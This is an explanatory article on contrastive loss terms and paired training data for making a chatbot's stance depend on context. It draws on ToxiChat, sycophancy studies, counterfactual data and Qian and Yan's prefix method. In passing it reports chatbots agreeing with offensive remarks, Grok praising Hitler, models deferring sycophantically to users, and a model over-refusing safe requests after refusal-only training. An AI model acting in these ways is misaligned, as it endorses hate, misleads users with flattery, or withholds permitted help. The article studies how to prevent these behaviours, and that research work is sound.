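# Contrastive loss terms for making a language model's behaviour depend on context

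## What it means for a model's behaviour to depend on context

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on the kind of reply they want. Some of the behaviour they want, such as writing grammatical sentences, is the same in every situation. Other behaviour should change with the situation. For example, a chatbot may agree with an ordinary remark about traffic, but it should not agree with a remark that insults an ethnic group. The *context* is the part of the input that determines which behaviour is right, which in this example is the user's last turn.

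Contrastive loss terms are one way to train a model to follow such a rule. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training examples, and training adjusts the model to lower it. A contrastive term is a part of the loss that is high when two things that should differ are too similar, such as the model's internal states after an ordinary remark and after an offensive one.

### Replies that offend only in context

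Whether a reply is offensive can depend on what it responds to. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Reddit user who calls a group of religious people psychotic, to which a chatbot answers, "Thank you for saying what I was thinking!" The answer contains no offensive words, so a filter that reads it alone lets it through. Such a filter measures *self-toxicity*, how offensive a reply is when read without the user's turn. It misses *stance*, whether the reply supports, denies, questions or merely comments on what the user said.

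Two years earlier Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had described the same difficulty with the sentence "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" They asked crowdworkers to slip offensive messages past a classifier and retrained the classifier on the messages that got through. By the third round the workers' average score had fallen from 4.56 to 1.6 out of 5. Then the researchers gave the workers a piece of conversation to continue, and the score rose again to 2.89, because workers could now suggest something offensive without saying it outright. The best classifier that read the whole conversation reached an F1 score of 66.4 on these messages, against 59.0 for the same design reading only the last message. (F1 combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that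 are correct.)

Context also changes human judgements, in both directions. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) recounts two experiments in which raters were shown context. In one, with 250 Wikipedia comments, seeing the preceding comment changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In the other, with 8,000 tweets, the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found that adding conversation led raters to judge posts about some groups more harshly and posts about others less harshly. Existing detection tools agreed with the targeted groups on 63.6% of posts overall and 59.6% of posts with added conversation.

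### ToxiChat

Baheti and colleagues were the first to measure how chatbots' stance varies with the offensiveness of the remark they are replying to, and later work on the problem starts from their data. Their corpus, ToxiChat, holds 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They drew half at random and, because offensive comments are rare in a random sample, picked the other half from threads whose last comment a classifier had rated offensive. To each thread they added a reply from DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and one from OpenAI's GPT-3. Five crowdworkers per thread then marked each comment as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards each earlier comment.

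Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and 12.89% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so those who reply tend to approve. DialoGPT and GPT-3 reproduced the pattern, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. This reduced its profanity, which appeared in only 3.35% of its offensive replies, but didn't remove its tendency to agree with offensive comments.

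The stance labels are noisy. Agreement between workers was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a reply counted as agreeing if two of the five workers thought so. However, the combined labels matched a careful annotator's labels well in a check of 40 threads. This kind of noise also can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 42% and 13%, and a similar, threefold difference appeared in an automatic analysis of 5 million further threads.

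Baheti and colleagues also tried to change the models, most successfully by training DialoGPT further on replies that their classifiers had rated both safe and neutral. Two annotators compared the resulting model with the original on 250 offensive threads. Agreement fell from 21.2% to 17.2% of replies, a relative reduction of 19%, and offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4%, a relative reduction of 29%. The drop in agreement amounts to ten replies, so chance could account for it. Disagreement rose only slightly, from 7.2% to 8.4%, which is unsurprising because the researchers had found too few confidently disagreeing replies to train on and had left them out.

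Politeness training reduces a model's own offensiveness but can make it agree more often with offensive remarks. When the researchers in the same experiments trained on safe replies without regard to stance, automatic scoring on 500 offensive threads showed offensive replies falling from 29.6% to 16.0% while agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Facebook's Blender chatbot, whose developers had finished its training on polite conversations, showed a similar pattern. In the human evaluation, it was the least offensive of the four models but agreed most often, and it often opened its replies to offensive remarks with phrases like "I know right?"

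Later chatbots have had the same problem. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, and the company apologised, as AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports. A statement from Grok's account, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, attributed the behaviour to a few lines in the chatbot's instructions. One line told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which made its behaviour depend on context in the wrong way, by reinforcing any hate speech already in the thread. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's public conversations, ran a toxicity classifier over Grok's responses and flagged only 0.09% of them, but a reading of the responses found that the model sometimes adopted the register of hostile users.

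### Four cells, and two ways to measure them

*Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (Qian and Yan, 2023) turns the ToxiChat problem into an explicit rule. It classifies each exchange by whether the user's turn is offensive and whether the reply supports that turn. A later section covers its training method.

| | Reply does not support the user | Reply supports the user |
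|---|---|---|
| **User's turn is not offensive** | allowed | allowed |
| **User's turn is offensive** | allowed | forbidden |

Only one of the four cells is forbidden, so a model that never supports anybody satisfies the rule. In the arithmetic examples in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user states a belief about 18 − 12 and the model agrees or disagrees. Two cells are wrong there, agreeing with a false belief and disputing a true one, so a model that disputes everything is wrong whenever the user is right. In conversation, no single failure to support an ordinary remark can be called an error, but a chatbot that withholds support from every remark is still a poor one. Qian and Yan therefore also require the model's stance towards ordinary remarks to stay close to what it was before the intervention.

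Two quantities help to separate these requirements. The *level* of a behaviour is how often it occurs within one context, and the *context gap* is the difference between its levels in two contexts. Suppose one model denies what the user said in 60% of its replies to offensive turns and 60% of its replies to ordinary turns, so its context gap is 0. Another does so in 60% of its replies to offensive turns and 20% of its replies to ordinary ones, so its gap is 40 percentage points. A researcher who tests only offensive turns will measure 60% for both models and judge them equally safe. However, the first model shows *blanket behaviour*, meaning that its level is the same in every context, so its replies give no evidence that it distinguishes offensive turns from ordinary ones.

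Baheti and colleagues tested their controlled models only on offensive threads, so their 19% reduction is a change in level, and the controlled model's context gap is unknown. There is some reason to suspect that training made the model more neutral in every context, because the training examples for stance came only from threads whose comments were all safe, and so did not link neutrality to offensive content. The Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about 29 percentage points more often than with safe ones, which is the opposite of the context gap a developer would want.

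Recent studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken views, show that an intervention can easily make a model agree less often without making it better at distinguishing correct views from mistaken ones. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented both sides of 25 topics to the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then added a vector to its internal states that was meant to make it less sycophantic. On factual questions, the model had rarely agreed with the false side, and that did not change, but its agreement with the true side, for example that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. Testing only the false side would not have revealed this drop. The effect was somewhat selective, since agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had been agreeing with both sides, which were mostly matters of taste.

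Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopt an answer when a user suggests it and when an apparently reliable source suggests it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, a context gap of 6 points. Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%, a gap of 20 points. Opus is far less sycophantic if judged only by how often it adopts the user's answer, but its behaviour depends less on who suggests the answer. When instructed not to defer to users, models also deferred less to reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 across the commercial models). Evaluations often miss this because most earlier ones, according to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), count the correct answers a model abandons under pressure but not the wrong answers it corrects.

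A measured context gap is also only as reliable as the classifier used to measure it. If a stance classifier catches 80% of denials and wrongly flags 10% of other replies in both contexts, the 40-point gap above shrinks to 28 points, which is tolerable. Unequal errors are worse. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of replies to ordinary turns and 25% of replies to offensive ones, a model that never denies anything appears to have a 15-point gap. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) proves the general form of this for statistics that compare comments at different places in a conversation, and documents a case in which Claude Haiku rated comments for toxicity. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless news comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it at least four times. Because replies deeper in a thread address people more often, Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise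 with depth, while human labels showed a slight fall. Showing Haiku the preceding comment increased the distortion. This matters now because Google's Perspective, for years the usual automatic toxicity scorer, closes at the end of 2026, and language models will probably replace it.

In ToxiChat, human annotators found DialoGPT almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with ordinary ones. Qian and Yan scored newly generated DialoGPT replies with an automatic stance classifier and found almost no gap, with average support scores of 0.253 after offensive turns and 0.262 after ordinary ones. The two studies used different replies and stance categories, so neither result refutes the other, but anyone claiming a context gap should always name the instrument used to measure it.

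### The ordinary training loss

The standard way to teach a model a behaviour is to show it examples and reduce the *language-modelling loss*. For a context $c$ and a reply made of the words $r_1, \dots, r_T$, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t},\, c)$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the word that came next, given the context and the earlier words $r_{<t}$ of the reply. The lower this probability, the more it adds to the loss, and a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. Because the probability is conditioned on the context, the model can use the context to lower the loss, but how much this helps depends on the data.

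Learning to distinguish contexts can reduce a model's loss very little. For example, one user turn in ten might be offensive in the training data, with replies denying 60% of offensive turns and 20% of ordinary ones. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of turn does best by predicting denials at the average rate, 24%. Its uncertainty about whether the next reply will be a denial then adds 0.551 nats per reply to the loss. For a model that does distinguish them, the figure is 0.518, so learning the distinction lowers the loss by only 0.033 nats per reply. If a ten-word reply has a loss of around 4 nats per word, or 40 in all, this reduction is less than a thousandth of the total, and training will mostly improve vocabulary and grammar.

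A model can still learn the rule, because the lowest possible loss belongs to a model that uses the context, and a large model with millions of examples can pick up many regularities worth a thousandth each. It is most likely to miss the rule when examples are few or when one behaviour dominates them. ToxiChat has roughly one agreeing comment for every ten neutral ones and one disagreeing comment for every forty. The simplest stance classifier that Baheti and colleagues trained on it scored an F1 of 0.894 on neutral comments and 0.000 on disagreeing ones, even though they had weighted mistakes on the two rare classes a hundred times more heavily. The mechanism is the same for a chatbot. Giving one answer for every input fits most of the data, and the remaining examples affect training too little to change that.

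Qian and Yan point out another weakness in their own setting. Their data label each user turn as offensive or not, but the language-modelling loss doesn't use these labels. The model therefore has to learn that offensiveness, out of everything that varies between remarks, is the feature that matters. And when the examples have the wrong gap, as raw Reddit threads do, the loss trains the model to copy it.

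### A loss with a margin

A contrastive term supplies the missing pressure by comparing two cases directly. The form that Qian and Yan use goes back to Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, who worked on images. They wanted a network that turns each image into a point, with similar images close together and dissimilar images far apart. For each pair of training images they computed the distance $d$ between the two points and applied one of two losses:

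$$\text{similar pair: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2 \qquad\qquad \text{dissimilar pair: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max(m - d,\; 0)^2$$

The number $m$ is the *margin*. For a dissimilar pair, the loss is highest when the two points coincide, shrinks as they separate, and is zero once they are at least $m$ apart. With a margin of 1, and leaving out the factor of one half as later authors often do, the loss is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.01 at 0.9. At 1.2, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Hadsell and colleagues compare this to a spring that repels two points when they are closer than its rest length but never pulls them back when they are further apart. Without the cut-off, training could keep lowering the loss by moving dissimilar pairs ever further apart, at the expense of everything else the network has to do.

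Hadsell and colleagues call the term for dissimilar pairs crucial. If training used only similar pairs, the network could bring the loss to zero by sending every image to the same point. Researchers call this failure collapse. It resembles blanket behaviour in that the output is constant and so carries no information about the input.

Their experiments also show that the choice of pairs alone can determine which differences a network keeps and which it learns to disregard. They took images of handwritten 4s and 9s and added copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they counted images as similar if their pixels were close, the network sorted the digits into five clusters, one for each position. When they used the same loss but also counted each image as similar to its own shifted copies, the clusters disappeared and position no longer affected the result.

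### Two replies, or two contexts

A contrastive loss for a conversational model can compare either two replies or two contexts. A loss that compares replies holds the context fixed and pushes a supportive reply to an offensive remark far from an unsupportive reply to the same remark. A loss that compares contexts pushes the state that guides the model's reply after an offensive remark far from the state that guides it after an ordinary remark.

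The two comparisons act on different quantities, as an example with probabilities in place of internal states shows. Let $p_1$ be the model's probability of denying an offensive turn and $p_0$ its probability of denying an ordinary one. Contrasting replies within the offensive context separates $p_1$ from $1 - p_1$, which changes the level and does not involve $p_0$. A model that denies everything, with $p_1 = p_0 = 1$, therefore satisfies this term completely. Contrasting contexts separates $p_1$ from $p_0$, and the distance between them is the context gap. For the model that denies everything, this distance is 0, so the penalty is the full $m^2$.

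Contrasting contexts therefore penalises blanket behaviour, whereas contrasting replies does not. But a distance has no sign, so a model that supports offensive remarks and denies ordinary ones, with $p_1 = 0$ and $p_0 = 1$, separates the contexts as far as the model a developer wants. Another part of the loss has to determine which behaviour belongs to which context, and the language-modelling loss on well-chosen replies can do that. The distance also doesn't show why two contexts produce different states. If the offensive remarks in the training data happen to be shorter than the ordinary ones, a model can reach the margin by responding to length, so the choice of examples for each comparison matters as much as the formula.

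## Collecting paired examples, and what pairing achieves without a contrastive term

To train a model to treat two contexts differently, a developer first has to collect examples of both. These can be two unrelated groups of inputs, *matched pairs* whose members share features such as topic and tone, or *minimal pairs* whose members differ only in the feature that should change the behaviour. The choice matters even without a contrastive term, because a model can learn from paired data under the ordinary language-modelling loss.

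### Three ways to pair two contexts

The table shows one offensive user turn with an ordinary turn of each kind.

| Kind of pairing | Offensive turn | Ordinary turn |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched groups | "The immigrants on my street are a disgrace." | "Does anyone have a good recipe for lentil soup?" |
| Matched pair | "The immigrants on my street are a disgrace." | "The roadworks outside my house never seem to end." |
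| Minimal pair | "The immigrants on my street are a disgrace." | "The potholes on my street are a disgrace." |

Unmatched groups are the easiest to collect, because each input needs only a label. ToxiChat is an example, since it doesn't pair each offensive thread with a matching safe one. A large collection averages out chance differences between the groups, but not systematic ones. If offensive remarks are usually angrier than ordinary ones, a model can separate the groups by anger, and will then withhold agreement from someone who is angry but not offensive, such as a person complaining about potholes.

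In the matched pair, both remarks are complaints about the neighbourhood of similar length, so topic, mood and length no longer separate them. However, matching removes only the differences the developer thought of. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives two requests that share a risky word: "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model can't tell these apart by the word "shoot", but if most harmful requests in the data begin with "how", it can still use the opening word.

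Someone also has to find or write the counterpart, which has become easy now that software can generate it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) turned each harmful political prompt in their training data into two new prompts on the same topic, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer, and automatically discarded pairs that were off-topic or degenerate.

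Minimal pairs leave the fewest unwanted differences and have usually required the most human work. They can also teach a model the wrong rule. In the table, the two remarks about the street differ only in the word "immigrants", so a model could learn to treat any mention of immigrants as offensive.

### Editing examples by hand

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to edit film reviews, turning negative reviews positive or positive ones negative without unnecessary changes. One worker changed a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Researchers call the originals and edits together *counterfactually augmented data*. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65, so a thousand pairs would cost $650 and take around 83 hours, not counting any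 checking.

A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. When trained only on edited reviews, it correctly classified 89.1% of edited reviews but only 62.5% of originals. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. A film's genre helped to predict the verdict in the original data but not in the combined data, because each genre now appeared equally often with both verdicts.

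A second task in the same work shows more clearly how pairing removes a shortcut. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis still got 69% of the original examples right, because crowdworkers had tended to use certain words when writing contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues then had workers rewrite premises without changing the hypotheses, so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. They also collected edits to the hypotheses. After training on the combined data, the hypothesis-only classifier did hardly better than guessing.

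Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used small edits to test models instead of training them, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A *contrast set* is a test example and slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. For a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other in an image, the altered versions mention cats, or three dogs. Researchers who knew each dataset well made the edits, usually in one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Edits to sentences for grammatical parsing took 15 minutes each.

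Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every member correctly. This measure is useful for context-dependent behaviour in general, because a model that gives the same answer to both members of each minimal pair is right half the time but has a consistency of zero. On a task about pairs of images, a leading model of the time scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the altered examples, and was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. The altered examples were not much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

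They chose not to supply contrast sets of the same kind for training, because a model could learn simple patterns from the edits themselves.

### Features that the edits leave unchanged

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed that this can happen, and why. In one of their examples, the premise says that a woman's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis says that two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number of children is the same in the original and the edit, even though the right answer is different.

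The consequence is easiest to see with labels written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. If a feature has the value $x$ in the original, with label $y$, and the same value in the edit, with label $-y$, then its average product with the label over the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,x \cdot y + x \cdot (-y)\,\right] = 0$$

The feature is therefore uncorrelated with the label, and the linear model that Joshi and He analyse gives it no weight. This is desirable for a film's genre, but the model also gives no weight to relevant features that no editor changed. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry a small enough part of the real signal, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on unedited data.

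Their experiments with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, show the same effect. They trained it on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with the same model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replace single words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that involve negation. By contrast, training on replacements of whole phrases, which is a broad category, also helped with insertions and single-word replacements. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

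Editors' habits can also introduce new shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and negation words accompanied contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. On a test in which a negation word appears without a contradiction, a model scored 49.6% when trained on edited data, compared with 57.5% when trained on the same amount of unedited data.

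For offensive language, this can mean mistaking the mention of a group for an attack on it. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech with and without edited examples, then tested them on posts that mention gender or identity. With edited data, the language model BERT missed 33% of sexist posts instead of 64%, but wrongly flagged 37% of harmless posts instead of 16%. For hate speech, misses fell from 44% to 24% and false alarms rose from 36% to 43%. Swapping the gender or identity words generally produced the most false alarms, and mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced them. But on a separate suite of hand-written hate-speech tests, edited data lowered BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8%, partly because the model stopped flagging praise of minorities.

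These results suggest pairing each offensive turn with more than one edit. For the remark about immigrants, a developer could use both the version about potholes and a second edit, "The immigrants on my street are a delight". The mention of immigrants and the word "disgrace" would then each appear in an ordinary turn, and only their combination would be offensive.

It is doubtful whether hand-made minimal edits are worth the effort as training data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding edited examples helped a model on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones. Joshi and He found an advantage for edited inference data only below about 2,000 examples. The effect also depended on the model. BERT did about equally well with and without edits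 (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse with them (70.0% against 73.8%). If that trend continues, today's much larger models will gain even less, although none of these experiments involved a chatbot's replies.

A varied collection of matched pairs seems more useful than a uniform collection of minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) automatically generated freer rewrites of reviews, and in some settings these trained better sentiment classifiers than hand-made minimal edits did.

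### Pairs in which the context reverses the answer

Another design keeps the material fixed and changes only the context in which the model judges it, whereas minimal edits change the material itself. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of this kind for *reward models*, which score replies so that developers can train chatbots to produce better ones.

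In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses vitamins and the history of the Hawaiian pizza, and the other discusses sales. The first is better if the context specifies nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if the context is about the effect on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and replies. Some contexts are short criteria, and others describe the user's situation. There are 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. In a small check, people agreed with the intended preferences in 97% of cases for criteria and 95% for situations.

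The design makes the context indispensable. Under the standard assumption in this field, which Pitis and colleagues adopt, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Let $d_1$ be this difference in the context where A is better and $d_2$ the difference in the context where B is better. The usual loss for the pair is

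$$-\ln \sigma(d_1) - \ln \sigma(-d_2)$$

A model that ignores the context has $d_1 = d_2$. Its lowest possible loss is $2 \ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per comparison, which it reaches when both are zero. A model that uses the context can bring the loss close to zero. In the earlier example of a chatbot learning from ordinary conversations, distinguishing the contexts saved only 0.033 nats per reply. Although this loss compares replies rather than contexts, it penalises a model for behaving the same way in both contexts, because the data contain both with opposite answers.

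Without the context, every model that Pitis and colleagues tested chose correctly about half the time, as it should. With the context, a reward model based on Mistral 7B chose correctly 86.7% of the time when the context was a criterion and 74.9% when it was a situation. After further training on the new data, mixed with general preference data, it reached 98.5% and 96.2%, compared with 90.1% and 74.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. Its accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset made by others in which the right choice also depends on context. This gain is more informative, because the contexts in the first test came from the same generator as the training contexts.

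The trained model was less reliable with unusual contexts. Pitis and colleagues told models to look for bad examples and give poor replies high ratings. On real chatbot conversations, the trained model's choices still agreed with people's ordinary preferences 51.8% of the time, down from 64.8% before training. A model that followed the instruction would have agreed with them far less than half the time.

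An older dataset, Preference Bench, shows why the reversal is needed. It also supplies a context for each comparison, but the same Mistral model scored 89.4% without the context and 91.5% with it, so a model can do well on Preference Bench while almost ignoring the context.

### Both sides of a boundary under the ordinary loss

A contrastive term is only worth adding if it beats ordinary training on the same pairs. The two differ in a precise way. Suppose each pair consists of an example $E^+$ from one context and an example $E^-$ from the other, and that training averages their ordinary losses $\ell$. The expected loss is

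$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell(E^+) + \ell(E^-)}{2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(E^+)] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(E^-)]$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which $E^+$ belongs with which $E^-$. Pairing therefore affects what the dataset contains and which examples the model sees in the same update, but not the quantity that training minimises. A margin loss can't be split this way, because it depends on the distance between the two members of a pair.

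Even so, ordinary losses can teach a model a fairly narrow distinction when the data cover both sides of it. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. In one experiment, they trained it only on refusals. Its refusal rate rose from 9.47% to 84.75% on harmful political prompts, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous.

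Training data that included pairs of harmful and harmless prompts produced a much more selective model. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. The context gap grew from 59 to 84 percentage points. The training combined the ordinary loss on refusals with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and neither term compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. The training sets with and without these pairs also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not account for all of the improvement.

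In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary loss and produced contrast purely by choosing which examples to show. They trained models to translate and to write database queries, with a few worked examples in each prompt. When the examples were random, the models learned to do without them and gained little even from an example almost identical to the new task. When the examples were always similar to the task, the models did worse on tasks for which no similar example existed, and were somewhat more prone to copy from the prompt regardless of relevance. The relevance of the examples did not vary in either case, so training did not reward checking it. Mixing random and similar examples, both within and across prompts, produced models that used relevant examples when they were available and coped when they were not.

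### J-ICL: separating the data from the pairing

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much pairing adds. It studies *in-context learning*, in which a model infers a rule from worked examples in its prompt and applies it to a new question. The model should usually follow the examples, but not if they illustrate a false theory and the question is about the real world.

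To test this, Li and colleagues wrote 3,500 questions. In one, a user announces a new law of mechanics, that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The true answer is 8 newtons, and the invented law gives 24. The *Reality Rate* is the share of true answers among responses that match either the true answer or the one the false rule implies. Qwen3-8B scored 27.51% before further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of six leading models in the comparison, scored 55.08%.

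Their training method, J-ICL, uses prompts called episodes. In a positive episode, the examples follow a rule that applies to the question. For instance, the examples show ordinary letter counting, and the question is how many times "a" occurs in a sentence. In the matching negative episode, according to the prompt, the user has privately proposed adding 1 to every count. The examples follow this proposal, but the question is still about the ordinary count. The right answer is 6 in both episodes, although following the examples in the negative one would give 7.

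Training draws on three streams of data, with the total loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - a - b)\,\mathcal{L}_{U} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{+-} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{--}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{U}$ is the loss on general positive episodes, and $\mathcal{L}_{+-}$ is the loss on matched pairs of a positive and a negative episode. $\mathcal{L}_{--}$ is the loss on pairs of negative episodes that share a question but differ in the false rule, the arrangement of the examples or the wording. All three are averages of the ordinary language-modelling loss on the final answer. During training, $a$ rises from 0.05 to about 0.087 and $b$ from 0.35 to about 0.387, so matched pairs have a small weight.

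Both members of a matched pair have the same right answer, so a model that ignored the examples and counted the letters would get both right. The general positive episodes discourage this because they include tasks with labels specific to one dataset, for which the model needs the examples.

Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with parts of the data removed and gave the removed parts' weight to the rest. They also ran a control that used the same episodes in the same proportions but sampled them independently, so the members of a pair no longer appeared together. ICLEval is a standard test of in-context learning with valid examples. The last column, calculated from the published weights, gives the share of the loss that falls on negative episodes.

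| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reality Rate | ICLEval | Weight on negative episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.51% | 69.66% | none |
| Full J-ICL | 33.95% | 76.03% | 38–43% |
| Same episodes, drawn independently | 32.66% | 71.94% | 38–43% |
| No matched pairs | 31.11% | 73.14% | 37–42% |
| No pairs of negative episodes | 26.22% | 74.36% | 4–7% |
| No negative episodes at all | 17.25% | 74.66% | 0% |

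Most of the effect on the Reality Rate comes from the negative episodes in the data. Training without them made the model worse than the base model, because it learned to follow examples regardless of what they illustrated. Adding negative episodes without keeping the pairs together raised the rate by 15.4 points, from 17.25% to 32.66%. Keeping the pairs together added another 1.3 points.

The amount of negative data can also account for much of the apparent difference in importance between the two kinds of pairs. Removing the pairs of negative episodes lowered performance by 7.7 points, but it also removed most of the negative data. Removing the matched pairs lowered performance by 2.8 points and left the weight on negative data almost unchanged.

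The 1.3-point difference may be noise. Each rate is based on about 3,000 answers, so the standard error of the difference between two rates is roughly 1.2 points if the answers are independent. Li and colleagues also used the same random seed throughout, so the variation between training runs is unknown. On ICLEval, drawing the episodes independently lowered the score by 4.1 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Pairing may therefore have done more to help the model keep following valid examples than to help it reject false ones.

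More negative data is not always better either. J-ICL left the Reality Rate of the smaller Qwen3-4B at the base model's level. Raising the share of negative training units from 40% to 60% increased that model's rate from 27.43% to 34.71% but cut its ICLEval score from 73.14% to 62.89%. The full method had its largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, whose Reality Rate rose from 20.50% to 43.33%. A later section covers Li and colleagues' tests for shortcuts.

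For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training on the unpaired episodes accounts for 5.2 of the 6.4 points that J-ICL gained over the base model. Researchers who compare a contrastive method only with the base model would attribute such a gain to the contrastive term, even if it came from the data.

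## Contrasting internal states: the method of Qian and Yan

In December 2022, Qian and Yan published a method that adds two contrastive terms to the ordinary loss. Both terms compare the model's internal states, not its replies. Qian and Yan built the method on the medium-sized version of DialoGPT, a chatbot with 345 million parameters (the numbers that training normally adjusts). The chatbot is tiny by current standards and now of historical interest, but the method is still worth studying because it contrasts contexts very directly and its formulas are short enough to check by hand.

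Qian and Yan's method aims to enforce the rule with one forbidden cell, under which a chatbot must not support an offensive remark and should otherwise respond as it did before. They wanted a single system that would learn to recognise offensive turns as a by-product of learning how to answer them. The obvious alternative is to run a classifier on the user's turn and switch to a differently steered model if the turn is offensive. Qian and Yan object that the classifier adds parameters and that its mistakes carry over into the replies. The classifier they trained for comparison was right about 78.7% of test turns, so roughly one turn in five would have gone to the wrong model.

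### Prefixes

DialoGPT processes text in 24 layers. In each layer it computes two lists of 1,024 numbers for every word. The *key* determines how strongly later words attend to this word, and the *value* is the information they take from it. A prefix is a set of keys and values for extra positions that don't correspond to any words. The model attends to these positions as if they were part of the text, so the prefix influences what it writes.

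Qian and Yan used prefixes with ten positions. Each position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of the 24 layers, which makes 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per position and 491,520 for the whole prefix. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves DialoGPT's 345 million parameters unchanged. During training, Qian and Yan computed each prefix as the product of a smaller table and a large matrix. Afterwards they needed only the product and could discard both factors.

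Prefixes are attractive because they need little storage and add little time to generation. In earlier experiments for *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) measured how long GPT-2, the general-purpose model on which DialoGPT is based, took to write one short passage with different steering methods. It took 0.51 seconds on its own, 0.64 seconds with a prefix, and 11.2 seconds with a method that repeatedly corrects the model's internal states while it writes.

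### The toxicity prefixes

Self-toxicity doesn't depend on the user's turn, so a fixed prefix can control it. Qian and Yan therefore began by using a method from the GPT-2 experiments to train two toxicity prefixes, one on offensive replies and one on non-offensive replies.
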